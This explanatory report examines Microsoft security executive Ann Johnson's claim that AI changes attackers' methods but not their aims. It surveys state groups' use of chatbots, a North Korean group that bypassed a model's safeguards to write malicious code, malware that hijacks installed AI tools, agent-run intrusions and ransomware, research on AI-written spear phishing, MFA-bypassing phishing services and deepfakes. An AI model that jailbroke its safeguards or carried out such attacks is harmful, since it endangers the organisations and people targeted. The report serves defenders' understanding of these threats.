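# Ann Johnson's views on criminals and state-backed hackers who use AI

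## Ann Johnson's role at Microsoft and the record of her statements

Ann Johnson is a cybersecurity executive who worked at Microsoft from 2015 to 2026 and now leads the security business of the payments company Mastercard. In 2024 she became one of Microsoft's deputy chief information security officers (CISOs). A CISO is the executive responsible for protecting a company's own computers and data. Johnson has discussed artificial intelligence for years in interviews, in articles under her own name, and on *Afternoon Cyber Tea*, a podcast she hosted and Microsoft produced. She thinks criminals and state-backed hackers will use AI to do what they already do, but faster and on a larger scale, with much the same aims. She also thinks defenders can stay ahead if they use AI too and keep up the routine work of security.

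### From RSA Security to Microsoft

Johnson came to cybersecurity more or less by accident. According to Rubin (2026), in *At the crossroads of AI, cybersecurity and commerce*, she had a place at law school and the offer of a scholarship, but went to Los Angeles and ended up in technology. Her degree is in communications and political science, according to Mastercard's *Ann Johnson*. When Microsoft interviewed several of its deputy CISOs in June 2025, she described how she later moved into security. She was working for a company whose staff carried a small RSA Security device for logging in from outside the office. The device fascinated her, she learned everything she could about it, and she applied for a job at RSA, which hired her in 2000.

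At RSA, Johnson built up the business that checked people's identities when they banked or paid by card online, and after thirteen years she was a vice-president. According to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, she then became president and chief operating officer of Qualys, which sells tools for finding weaknesses in computer systems, then chief executive of Boundless Spatial, a mapping-software firm, and in 2015 general manager of Microsoft's enterprise cybersecurity group. By her own account, Microsoft recruited her because its customers urgently wanted to secure the data they kept in Office and in Azure, its cloud service, and she knew how to talk to them about it when the company did not.

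From the start, Johnson's work at Microsoft was largely explaining security to the people who buy it. In Last Week in AWS's *The Latest on Microsoft Security with Ann Johnson* (2025), a conversation with the cloud economist Corey Quinn, she said she was neither a coder nor an engineer and had grown up "as an architect". She meant a network architect, someone who plans how an organisation's computers connect, and she started early enough to have worked with Token Ring, a method of linking office machines that Ethernet later displaced. She last wrote code at college, for a game of Pong. She treats security as a problem of architecture and data. In her view, an organisation usually has evidence that someone is attacking it but fails to see it in time.

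That background equips her to judge how attacks fit together and how they affect a business. On narrower matters, such as how well an AI model can write malicious code, she presumably repeats what specialists tell her.

### The Customer Security Management Office

Igor Tsyganskiy became Microsoft's CISO at the end of 2023 and decided the job was too large for one person. Over the following year, he and the company appointed fourteen deputies. Most are responsible for a product or a shared service. Mark Russinovich, for example, became the deputy for Azure and reports to both Tsyganskiy and the executive who runs the Azure business.

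Johnson began running Microsoft's Customer Security Management Office in May 2024, a post in which she was not responsible for a product. She described two jobs for the office: talking directly to customers about how Microsoft secures itself, and handling all outside engagement for the CISO's organisation so that the engineers could get on with their work. She told SecurityWeek that customers kept asking how Microsoft hunts for intruders, which products it uses, and whether they could measure themselves against it. Tsyganskiy also wanted people who could write the blog posts and appear on the podcasts. Microsoft's *Ann Johnson*, a conference biography, credits her with an internal role as well, leading security risk management for the sales and partner organisation.

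From 2024 until her departure, Johnson's job was to speak publicly for Microsoft's security organisation. She had close access to the people who defend one of the most heavily attacked companies in the world. She also had a duty to protect Microsoft's reputation at a time when, as she conceded to Quinn, the company had deserved criticism and had years of neglected maintenance to clean up.

Microsoft changed its head of security on 4 February 2026. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella told employees that Hayete Gallot was returning from Google to run security, and that Charlie Bell, who had built the security organisation, would work on engineering quality. Johnson reported to Tsyganskiy, who had reported to Bell. Nadella did not mention Johnson, and her departure a few weeks later may have been unrelated. Her title had also changed. One copy of the page for Microsoft's *Afternoon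 Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson* lists her as Corporate Vice President and Executive Security Advisor, and Mastercard's account of her career lists that advisory role alongside the deputy CISO post.

By 23 April 2026, Rubin, who works in Mastercard's communications department, was introducing Johnson as Microsoft's former deputy CISO and announcing that she would start at Mastercard on 4 May. Her latest confirmed post is Executive Vice President, Security Solutions, at Mastercard. She published an article under that job title on 21 May 2026, and the company also lists her as a member of its management committee.

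### Whose words are whose

Johnson has a large public record, and people can easily credit her with things that others said. The record consists of four kinds of material.

Interviews are the best guide to what Johnson thinks, especially when the interviewer pushes her. When Quinn complained that companies were relabelling old products as AI, she agreed and joked that every year at the industry's big conference is "the year of" something, a remark unlikely to appear in a Microsoft press release. But published interviews are often edited or paraphrased. Rubin edited the Mastercard conversation for length and clarity. In SecurityWeek's article, it is harder to tell which views on AI are Johnson's. The journalist, Kevin Townsend, quotes her as saying "I don't think the threat landscape evolves all that much", then explains in his own words that she thinks attackers' motive, intent and target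 do not change, only the engineering of the attacks. He then lists what AI might do for an attacker, such as finding weaknesses and writing new malicious software, without quotation marks or a clear sign of whether the list is hers or his. The quotation is solid evidence of her opinion, and the paraphrase is good evidence because Townsend had just spoken to her, but the list is safest attributed to him.

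Articles under Johnson's own name show which views she was willing to sign. They include posts on Microsoft's official blog and *Security in the age of agentic* (Johnson, 2026), which she wrote for Mastercard. Some of them introduced products. Microsoft published her post announcing new cloud-based security technology in February 2019, and another on delivering "the promise of security AI" a year later. Her signed articles are also a poor source of facts about attackers unless she gives her evidence. In the Mastercard piece, she writes that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a newly found weakness from days to hours, but she cites nothing to support this. The article shows that she believes the claim, but other sources are needed to establish whether it is true.

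The Mastercard material dates from after Johnson left Microsoft, so it offers a rough check on whether her opinions were merely her employer's. In April 2026 she was still predicting that, even with AI, "the good guys are going to stay ahead". The check is only rough because Mastercard also sells security services.

*Afternoon Cyber Tea* is the largest part of the record and the easiest to misread, because in most episodes Johnson asks the questions and the guest answers them. The expert in Microsoft's *Security and Agentic AI* (2025) is Yonatan Zunger, then the company's deputy CISO for artificial intelligence. In Microsoft's *Dawn Song* (2026), Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presents research on AI models that find unknown flaws in software and produce working attacks on them. Quoting that research as "Ann Johnson's podcast warns" would attribute Song's claim to Johnson. The show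 went on what Microsoft's *Reflecting on 100 Episodes of Afternoon Cyber Tea* calls an indefinite hiatus after its hundredth episode, but later returned. Episode 130, Microsoft's *Building Resilience in a World of Constant Threats* (2026), appeared on 28 April 2026, six days before Johnson started at Mastercard.

Microsoft states on the main page of its show *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson* that guests' opinions are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of Microsoft or Johnson. It makes no such disclaimer there about Johnson's own opinions.

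Johnson speaks for herself on the podcast, mostly at the beginning and the end. Microsoft's *The Best of Afternoon Cyber Tea 2025* (2026) opens and closes with monologues in which she looks back on the year. In the second, she says that 2025 "was not about new threats, it was about new response". That is her own view, though rather polished. She also gives opinions between questions, and tells Microsoft's communications chief that she considers herself a "cyber optimist". Her questions are weaker evidence of her views, because a good host will often put a view to a guest just to hear the reply.

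This report attributes a view to Johnson if she stated it in her own voice, whether in an answer, a signed article, a monologue or a plain assertion to a guest. It counts a guest's view as hers only if she then endorsed it.

The last kind of material comes from other people at Microsoft. The main example is the Digital Defense Report, the company's yearly survey of attacks and defences. Microsoft released the 2025 edition on 16 October of that year. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence teams, which track hacking groups, also publish their findings and produce a podcast separate from Johnson's. Microsoft lists Elliot Volkman as its host. Such reports are evidence of what attackers do, so they can support or weaken her opinions, but they cannot show what her opinions are, even on the many points where she would probably agree.

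### The vocabulary of attacks

People in the industry use *threat actor* for any person or group that carries out or attempts cyberattacks. Much of what threat actors do begins with *phishing*, which means writing to people under a false identity to get a password, money or access. Even experts can fall for it. Troy Hunt, who runs a service that tells people whether their data has leaked, described on Johnson's podcast how he was phished in 2025. He was jet-lagged when he got an email that seemed to come from Mailchimp, the company that sends out his newsletter, saying that spam complaints had locked his account. He followed the link, entered his password and six-digit security code, and realised about five seconds too late that the site was fake. *Spear phishing* is phishing with a message tailored to one target, such as an email to Hunt that mentioned his flight.

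Phishing is a form of *social engineering*, which means getting into a system by deceiving people instead of breaking the technology. Social engineering doesn't require email. For example, an attacker might call a company's help desk, claim to be an employee locked out ten minutes before a big meeting, and persuade a sympathetic clerk to reset the password.

In *business email compromise* (BEC), an attacker poses as a colleague or supplier by email, usually to redirect a payment. For example, a bookkeeper gets an email that appears to be from the firm's regular builder, saying he has changed banks, and pays the next invoice to a thief. *Ransomware* is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand money. A dental practice hit by ransomware might find its appointments and X-rays unreadable and a ransom note on every screen.

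A *deepfake* is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI to imitate a real person. For example, a fraudster might use a woman's holiday videos to generate a copy of her voice, then phone her father and beg for money. A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can write, translate, summarise and produce computer code. ChatGPT runs on one, and a tenant who speaks little English might use it to turn a few notes into a polite letter to the landlord. An *AI agent* uses tools to carry out a series of steps with little or no human direction in between. Johnson gives the example of having an agent search the web for the best price, delivery and availability on a pair of shoes, so that she doesn't have to look through twenty sites.

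### Criminals, states and their weather names

Johnson divides threat actors by motive. Criminals want money, and she names ransomware and business email compromise (BEC) as their typical attacks. This report uses *state-affiliated actors* for what she and Microsoft usually call "nation-state actors", hacking groups that work for a government or have links to one. She told SecurityWeek that these groups are mostly after espionage and intelligence. A ransomware gang must eventually reveal itself to demand payment, whereas a spy reading a ministry's email wants to avoid detection and may stay in its systems for months.

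Microsoft uses the same division when it names groups. In April 2023 it began naming them after weather. The second word of each name is the family, which stands for either a country or a motive. Blizzard means Russia, Typhoon China, Sandstorm Iran and Sleet North Korea, while Tempest covers groups motivated by money. The first word distinguishes groups within a family. Willison (2024), in *How Microsoft names threat actors*, gives the examples Forest Blizzard, Charcoal Typhoon, Crimson Sandstorm and Emerald Sleet. The original table had eight countries. The current one has twenty-three, including the United States (Tornado), and has separate families for private companies in the hacking business (Tsunami) and for influence operations (Flood).

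A family name records either a country or a motive, so it can omit important information. A North Korean state group that robbed banks would still be a Sleet, and the name would not show that it stole money. Some groups have no family yet. Microsoft gives a cluster of activity that is new or that it cannot classify the temporary label Storm and a four-digit number, which do not indicate whether the people behind it work for a government or for themselves.

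## Her claim that AI changes attackers' methods but not their aims

Describing the threats she saw coming, Johnson told SecurityWeek that the threat landscape does not evolve "all that much". She said, "It continues to be financial attacks such as ransomware and BEC." She added that states continued to hack "largely for either espionage or intelligence gathering". She did not mention AI in the words Kevin Townsend quoted. His article looks back on Microsoft's appointment of its deputies during 2024, so the interview probably dates from the very end of that year or from 2025.

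The link to AI comes from Townsend's paraphrase. He reasoned that AI might make attacks faster, better and more numerous, but that criminals and state hackers already relied on software flaws, malicious software and social engineering. That is a fair extension of what she said, but she did not say in that interview that AI changes how attackers work but not what they want.

### Russinovich's answer to the same question

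Russinovich, the deputy for Azure, told SecurityWeek that "the primary threats are nation state actors and artificial intelligence." He said state hackers were boldly attacking companies such as Microsoft to get at their customers, and he did not expect them to stop. He said attackers would also use AI to probe and attack systems "in an automated manner that wasn't possible before".

Townsend treated the two answers as compatible, with Russinovich looking at the details and Johnson at the whole. They mostly are, because Johnson was listing who attacks and why, which excludes a tool like AI, while Russinovich was listing what worried him, which could include one.

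But Johnson and Russinovich disagree on two points. Johnson began with criminals, whom Russinovich left out. And if AI allows attacks that "weren't possible before", then attackers' methods have changed in kind, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the threat landscape barely evolves. The events of 2026 are mainly relevant to this second disagreement.

### What Johnson said in 2017 and 2025

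Johnson once sounded more like Russinovich. In Microsoft's *AI and cybercrime* (2017), an interview from an Interpol congress in Singapore, she said she expected criminals to use AI for more sophisticated attacks. Her example was "malware becoming adaptive in the wild", which she did not think was "that far off". Adaptive malware is malicious software that changes its behaviour to suit the machine it infects or to escape detection.

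She also said that the industry used to sort attackers into states, people after money, and people after fame or a political cause. That worked until five or six years earlier, but by 2017 the lines between them were "incredibly blurred" and attackers were cooperating as never before. This fits a little awkwardly with her later claim, which depends on telling criminals and states apart. She may have changed her mind, but more likely she thought that groups shared tools and people while each attack still had one of the old purposes.

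By November 2025 Johnson was stressing crime, telling her colleague Amy Hogan-Burney on her podcast that people talk a lot about states, but that cybercrime makes up a higher share of attacks and is mostly motivated by money (The CyberWire, *How Microsoft Is Redefining Global Cyber Defense*, 2025). Microsoft's figures from the previous month support this, with extortion and ransomware accounting for over 52% of the attacks whose motive Microsoft knew, and espionage for 4% (Strazdina, *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*, 2025).

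Those percentages probably understate espionage. They leave out attacks with no known motive, and competent spies try to hide their motives. They also count every attack equally, whether it holds a dental practice's data for ransom or reads a foreign ministry's email for a year. So they show that crime is more common, as Johnson said, but they don't measure which does more harm.

Hogan-Burney said in the same episode that states may also break into systems to prepare for a war, so that they can do damage when it starts. The opening statement of the 2026 Digital Defense Report from Microsoft (2026) mentions both this preparation and destructive attacks. Johnson's word "largely" allows for both, and neither depends on AI, but her summary of what states want was short.

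### Five state-affiliated groups and their chatbots

The best early test of Johnson's claim came in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described how five state-affiliated groups used LLMs. Microsoft had given OpenAI details of activity from computers and accounts it had already linked to the groups, so OpenAI could look for the groups among its own users.

Forest Blizzard, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. Microsoft thought the questions might relate to the war in Ukraine. The group also wanted help with basic scripts, short programs that automate routine jobs such as sorting files.

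Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, wrote to experts on North Korea under false names to draw out their opinions. It used LLMs to find more of these experts, draft messages that were probably for spear-phishing, and understand software flaws that were already public.

Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, produced phishing emails. In one, the group posed as an international development agency, and in another it tried to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. It also asked for code and for advice on avoiding detection inside a computer it had broken into.

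The two Chinese groups were more tentative. Charcoal Typhoon tried LLMs for research, scripting and translation, and for commands an intruder would need after a break-in. Salmon Typhoon used them much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and other hacking groups. The model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious.

Each group was using an LLM for work it already did, which strongly supports Johnson's claim. The companies reported that they had "not yet observed particularly novel or unique" techniques, and Microsoft described AI as one more productivity tool for attackers. The companies disabled all the accounts they had linked to the five groups.

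However, the companies would have missed a group that used an account nobody had connected to it, or that ran a model on its own machines. Microsoft was tracking 160 state groups at the time and offered these five as a sample.

Johnson seems not to have commented publicly on these findings. She discussed AI and deepfakes the following month in The CyberWire's *Inside the Smashing Security Podcast* (2024), an episode of her show, but didn't mention the findings. Her colleague Bret Arsenault, Microsoft's chief cybersecurity adviser, introduced them in Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, and Vasu Jakkal, who ran the security business, interviewed the company's analysts about them for a video.

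### AI as tradecraft

Two years later, in *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026), Microsoft found attackers using AI at almost every stage of an attack. Most still used it to produce text, code or media. People chose the objectives, targets and timing.

The North Korean IT workers whom Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet use this kind of help extensively to get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They asked AI tools for lists of names that would suit a given nationality, and for the skills employers wanted in particular job advertisements. They used a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and software to disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, they used AI to answer emails and write code, as many of their colleagues did. This helped them keep jobs they might otherwise have lost.

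Coral Sleet, another group in the same line of work, used AI to write and rewrite malicious software. It also used AI agents to help set up fake company websites and test its attacks, and it bypassed a model's safeguards to generate harmful code. Some of that code contained green tick and red cross emojis, and chatty comments explaining what the program was about to do. Microsoft took these as signs that an AI model had helped write the code.

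Microsoft thought this activity was probably meant to raise revenue. A state-affiliated actor seeking wages does not fit Johnson's division between criminals after money and states after secrets, though it fits her 2017 remark about blurred lines quite well. AI made it easier for one worker to keep up several false identities, but it did not create the motive. Microsoft acted against thousands of accounts connected with the scheme.

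Others at Microsoft were by now describing the situation much as Johnson had. In Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), a colleague of hers wrote from that year's RSAC security conference that "The objectives haven't changed". The colleague thought that tempo and scale had changed a great deal, however, and that a motivated individual could now launch attacks that once took the resources of a state or an organised gang.

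### Malware that consults a model

Johnson's prediction about adaptive malware has partly come true. Attackers have built programs that call an LLM while running to write new instructions or disguise their code. In October 2025, Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* told governments that autonomous malware could now adapt its tactics "on the fly". Five months later, Microsoft's threat analysts were more restrained in *AI as tradecraft*, calling such efforts "experimental and uneven" because models were slow to respond and often unreliable.

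The analysts' version is probably the better guide, since they were describing what they and others had found, while the summary for governments gives no examples to support its claim. But at least one case has had many victims. Microsoft (2026), in a digest for security chiefs of that year's Digital Defense Report, describes malware called "s1ngularity" that took over AI tools already installed on people's computers and used them to search for passwords and similar secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

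Johnson was right about the direction, but the technique she called "not that far off" took about eight years to appear, which is a long time in computing. Even then, it was rare.

### Agents that carry out the attack

In March 2026 Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use AI agents on a large scale. That changed within the year.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign that an AI agent had largely run. Microsoft describes a smaller role for the agent, saying it helped orchestrate the campaign. Either way, the purpose was spying, which is one of the aims on Johnson's list.

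In the spring of 2026, researchers showed that AI models could carry out an entire cyberattack in a laboratory. Microsoft reports that two of the strongest models of the time, Mythos and GPT-5.5, each completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got a similar result with GPT-5.5 in a simulation that it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Microsoft's simulated company had no defenders, so its result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against an active security team.

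Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about seven months behind at this kind of task. If that gap holds, attackers will have comparable models on their own machines around the start of 2027. OpenAI could close Forest Blizzard's accounts in 2024 because the group was using OpenAI's service, but there would be no account to close if a group ran a model on its own machines.

Attacks on real organisations followed. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise*, published in October 2026, describes an attack through ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT departments. A group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 sped up the attack with ARTEX, a system of AI agents for offensive security. (Offensive security means attacking systems to find their weak points, normally with the owner's permission.) The attackers were then able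 to misuse the credentials of applications in the Microsoft 365 accounts of other organisations.

In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used the same system to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for credentials their owners had left exposed. Agents then operated inside the affected organisations.

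Russinovich had said that states would attack companies to reach their customers and that AI would automate attacks. Storm-0940 did both at once, though he had also said that states were already doing the first. In Microsoft's account, AI added speed.

### The first automated ransomware

Criminals looked like less promising users of AI agents than state groups. In The CyberWire's *Fact vs Hype*, a January 2026 episode of Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast, Microsoft researcher Crane Hassold estimated that 90% to 95% of threat actors are after money. He argued that they want to do as little work as possible for it and that old tricks still make money, so AI "doesn't really do much for them". He expected state groups to make more use of it, because they will spend whatever time and money a goal requires. Hassold made good use of the continuity claim by predicting from attackers' motives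 which of them would take up AI.

About five months later, someone used an agent for extortion in an attack that the security firm Sysdig found and named JADEPUFFER. According to The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026), the agent broke in, stole credentials, wiped a working database and left a ransom note, with no human at the keyboard. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026) gives a more careful account, in which the agent did not carry out every step but made the attack faster and much less complicated for the person behind it.

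That person does not seem to have been an expert. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton, a colleague at the security firm Expel, thinks a human was still directing the model and was distinctly unskilled. The attacker had given no bitcoin address for the ransom, so the victim could not pay, and had kept no key to unlock the data, so paying would not have recovered it.

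Hassold's forecast missed this case, although his reasoning helps to explain it. People who want easy money will use an AI agent once that is the easy way to get it. Few may be doing so yet. In *Storm-3168*, Weizman and Mudi (2026) linked JADEPUFFER to intrusions in which attackers explored Azure accounts, looked for credentials and deleted resources. But Microsoft still described the volume of AI-orchestrated attacks as low, and found that people meaningfully directed most of the complex ones.

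### True, but how useful?

Nothing in this record shows an attacker acquiring a new motive because of AI, but it is hard to imagine what would. Thieves wanted money and governments wanted secrets long before there were computers, so Johnson's claim was always unlikely to be proved wrong. A company also cannot use it to decide how fast to install updates or whether to staff its security desk at night, because those decisions depend on how quickly attackers move. Terrell Cox, who took over Johnson's old post, emphasized something very different in Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, where he and his co-author wrote that AI was "changing the physics of cybersecurity".

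Johnson has a good reply, because she has also acknowledged that speed matters. In 2017 she told Microsoft's interviewer that cybercrime would get worse and that "we will have to act faster", and by May 2026 she was writing for Mastercard about attackers who needed hours where they had once needed days. Her point about aims concerns what to protect. Thieves want money whether a person or a program writes the fraudulent invoice, so a payments clerk is worth protecting in either case.

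How attackers get in has not changed much either. In the AI-orchestrated intrusions that resembled JADEPUFFER, Microsoft found that attackers consistently entered through internet-facing services that ran software with known flaws. The company's team of test attackers concluded that AI removes most of the effort of finding and using existing classes of attack, rather than creating a new one. An organisation that had read Johnson's interview and fixed its old software would have been better prepared for these attacks than one that had spent its time worrying about AI.

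This reply works better for motives than for targets, which, according to Townsend, Johnson also called constant. Attackers now go after AI systems themselves. Microsoft counted nearly 900,000 installations of fake AI assistants for web browsers, which copied people's conversations with chatbots. Johnson could correctly point out that the thieves wanted the code and passwords in those conversations, as they always have, but a security chief guarding only last year's targets would have missed the theft.

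The mix of attackers could also change even if each attacker's motive stays the same. If a lack of skill and money used to keep most would-be extortionists out, cheap agents will let more of them in, and some will be as careless as the person behind JADEPUFFER. A company that pays a ransom is counting on the gang to return the data so that future victims will pay too. The person behind JADEPUFFER presumably wanted money as much as any other extortionist, but left the victim without its database or any way to pay.

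## Phishing at scale, deepfakes and social engineering

Johnson believes that attackers change little, mostly because they can still deceive people. In the November 2025 episode on The CyberWire, Amy Hogan-Burney told her that people still click on phishing links and that social engineering is still one of the main ways into a system. Johnson agreed, adding that "there always will be a human element in cyber security".

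She has held this view for years. In Microsoft's *Afternoon Cyber Tea*, a post from the Covid period about her interview with the hacker Rachel Tobac, she wrote that most cyberattacks start with social engineering. In 2025 she put it to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's communications chief, as a management problem. "We can patch all day long," she said in a conversation that Microsoft included in the show's review of the year, but the company also needed over 200,000 people to take phishing seriously. (To patch is to install fixes for flaws in software.)

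Johnson does not think people are always the main problem. In Afternoon Cyber Tea's *Cybercrime and Storytelling with Jack Rhysider* (2025), she said that humans are "not necessarily even your weakest part" and that she could reasonably argue software flaws are. By the end of that year, she was saying that the industry's greatest vulnerability was its failure to invest in its people, not its code. Neither remark blames employees who click on phishing links.

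In Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report, whether most attacks start with deception depends on which attacks are counted. Of the break-ins that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, 28% began with phishing or social engineering, 18% with unpatched web systems and 12% with exposed remote-access services. Microsoft's Defender Experts watch customers' systems for signs of attack. Of the attacks they notified customers about, phishing accounted for 35%, a trick called ClickFix for another 47% and software flaws for 1%. In ClickFix, a fake pop-up or job application persuades someone to copy, paste and run a command on their own computer.

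The incident responders presumably see the more serious cases. If so, Johnson's "most" is accurate for everyday attacks, while her remark to Rhysider about software better describes the worst ones.

### How AI changes a phishing campaign

Phishing was becoming more convincing before criminals had chatbots. In June 2022, Johnson's own show released CyberWire's *Implementing Stronger Authentication*, an interview with the podcaster Dave Bittner. In it, Johnson said that people could no longer count on typos to give a message away and that the company logos looked legitimate. ChatGPT came out five months later, so good spelling is weak evidence that AI wrote an email.

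AI makes more difference to the work behind the message. Suppose a fraudster wants the passwords of 1,000 bookkeepers. An LLM with web access can look up each person's employer, suppliers and recent projects, then write to each of them in fluent English, Polish or Japanese and mention a builder whose invoice is due. Other AI tools can supply an address for a fake website. Microsoft describes software that analyzes real web addresses and produces thousands of convincing imitations within minutes.

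Without AI, researching and writing 1,000 good emails would take the fraudster 500 hours at half an hour per bookkeeper, so most fraudsters would send everyone the same bad one. With AI, tailoring each extra email takes very little work. State-affiliated groups such as Emerald Sleet had already tried LLMs for drafting messages, but they could always spend time on a valuable target. AI makes more difference for targets like the bookkeepers, who used to be too much trouble to approach individually.

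Hogan-Burney gave Johnson a real example of the change in language. Scammers in Indian call centres offered fake technical support to people in Japan, picking out older people who would be more susceptible. They used generative AI to impersonate Microsoft, mass-produce malicious pop-up messages and translate them into Japanese. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which goes after criminals' servers and web addresses, worked on the case with a Japanese cybercrime centre and India's federal police. Hogan-Burney said on The CyberWire that in May 2025 the operation led to six arrests, closed two illegal call centres and recovered $1.3 million for victims.

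She said that scams like this used to be limited to English. Someone in Osaka who would have closed a pop-up in clumsy Japanese now has less reason to be suspicious. But the scammers still needed call centres, presumably because people spoke to the victims who rang. AI helped the scammers find and reach victims, but Hogan-Burney did not say how much of the money they made by using it.

### The 54% figure and its source

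According to Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report, 54% of people clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% for standard attempts, and automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

Microsoft credits these numbers to an outside source, almost certainly *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which reports identical figures. The researchers divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person helped the AI.

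The AI matched the experts but did not beat them. Tailoring raised the click rate whether an expert or the AI did it, so AI made the expert unnecessary. If the same rates held for the 1,000 bookkeepers, a generic email would get 120 clicks for almost no work, while expert-tailored emails would get 540 but take 500 hours. AI would get the same 540 clicks for little more effort than the generic email. Profits could therefore multiply even though the emails are no better than a skilled fraudster's.

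The experiment was small, with an average of 25 people per group, so click rates of 54% and 12% mean roughly thirteen people clicked in one group and three in the other. One person's click changes a group's rate by about four percentage points. The gap is too wide to attribute to chance, but the higher rate may not be exactly 54% elsewhere.

Microsoft overstated the result in its April 2026 post from that year's RSAC conference. It wrote that "we are seeing" click-through rates reach 54%, as if it had measured them in real attacks, and called this a 450% increase. The AI emails got 4.5 times as many clicks (54% compared with 12%), which is a 350% increase.

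In a real campaign, a phishing email must first get past the filters, and a person who clicks must still enter a password or open a file before the attacker can steal anything. Johnson told Bittner in 2022 that machine learning had become "pretty smart" at detecting ordinary phishing, though she thought the industry was doing only a "reasonable" job overall.

### Phishing by subscription

Criminals can also subscribe to services that let them phish at scale. One such service was Tycoon2FA, which emerged in August 2023 according to Microsoft (2026). It specialised in defeating multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone.

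Tycoon2FA sat between the victim and the real website. The victim followed a link to a fake sign-in page, which passed whatever they typed to the real one. When the real site asked for the code, the victim entered that too, and the site sent back a session token, which keeps someone signed in. Tycoon2FA copied the token, and its customer could then use the account, even after the victim had changed the password.

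Microsoft linked the service to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations and tens of millions of emails a month. At its peak, it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft was blocking. Subscribers did not need to know how it worked. One supplier provided the email templates, another provided the infrastructure, and others sent the messages or turned the stolen access into money.

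In March 2026 the Digital Crimes Unit, working with Europol and other companies, seized 330 of the service's web domains. Paubox's *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline*, which draws on Microsoft's figures, puts Tycoon2FA's traffic at 1.2 million messages in June, down 92% from a monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025.

This is the closest thing to an experiment on what makes the scale possible. Attackers had the same access to LLMs in June as in February, and the main thing they had lost was the service, but its traffic collapsed. The service therefore probably mattered more for these emails than any AI that helped to write them, though Microsoft doesn't say how many of them AI wrote. The service and LLMs also work well together, since attackers who have both can do without technical skill or skill at writing.

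Phishing as a whole fell much less. Microsoft detected 2.7 billion email phishing threats in April and 2.4 billion in June, according to OffSeq's *Email threat landscape* (2026), which summarizes Microsoft's findings. Tycoon2FA's 15.1 million messages a month would have been less than 1% of such totals, so the 62% must come from a much narrower count and is a poor measure of Tycoon2FA's share of the world's phishing.

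By contrast, APWG (2026), an industry coalition against phishing, found that attacks rose by 10.1% in the second quarter, to 425,808 in June. APWG has usually counted phishing websites, not emails, so both trends may be real. June's total was the highest since April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and Tycoon2FA did not yet exist. If AI has transformed phishing, it has changed the quality of the messages or the choice of victims more than the number of attacks.

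The relief did not last. In the autumn edition of its *Email threat landscape* (2026), Microsoft reported a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of September. Attackers had also moved into Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling service, where messages typically bypass email filters. Paubox's headline figure is for *vishing*, or phishing by voice. Four years earlier, when text-message scams were the new tactic, Johnson had told Bittner that attackers who are stopped from using one route will use another.

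### Deepfakes and the telephone

Johnson discusses deepfakes most fully in the Afternoon Cyber Tea episode *Keren Elazari on the Hacker Mindset* (5 March 2024). Elazari is an Israeli security researcher. Johnson's theory was that fake audio would be a really big concern in the American presidential campaign then under way. She did not know whether fake videos were good enough yet.

Her example was a set of robocalls before the New Hampshire primary, which she said gave voters the wrong date. But the recording imitated President Biden and told people not to vote in the primary, as an expert recalls in Deloitte's *The democratization of deepfake technology brings new perils for business*. The error doesn't affect her argument, because the attack used audio either way.

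Elazari agreed about audio because a call can reach people who never watch videos online. But she thought Johnson was asking the wrong question about video, because imperfect fakes were already fooling people. She worried more that few people had tools to detect them. Johnson was more hopeful. She called detection technology "decent" but in need of wider use, and wanted governments and companies to run a "wholesale education campaign" for the public.

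Johnson's doubts about video now look mistaken. North Korean job applicants have since used face-swapping software on identity documents, and Microsoft warned in 2025 that a deepfake could defeat checks that require new customers to blink or turn their heads for the camera.

It is much harder to say how common such fraud is. From April 2024 to April 2025 Microsoft stopped $4 billion worth of fraud and scams, "many likely aided by AI content", and rejected 49,000 fraudulent attempts to join its partner programmes. It also blocked about 1.6 million fake sign-ups an hour. These figures cover fraud and bots, which were problems long before generative AI, and none of them is a count of deepfakes. The 2025 report also cites an outside estimate that the use of AI-generated identity documents grew by 195% worldwide, but without the starting number it is impossible to tell how many were used.

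Deepfakes may matter most where one successful call can earn criminals a lot of money. Microsoft notes that an impersonator can use one to carry out business email compromise (BEC) or persuade someone to reset a password. In Microsoft's 2025 report, BEC made up only 2% of observed threats but was the outcome of 21% of attacks, ahead of ransomware at 16%. Johnson has long named both among criminals' main methods.

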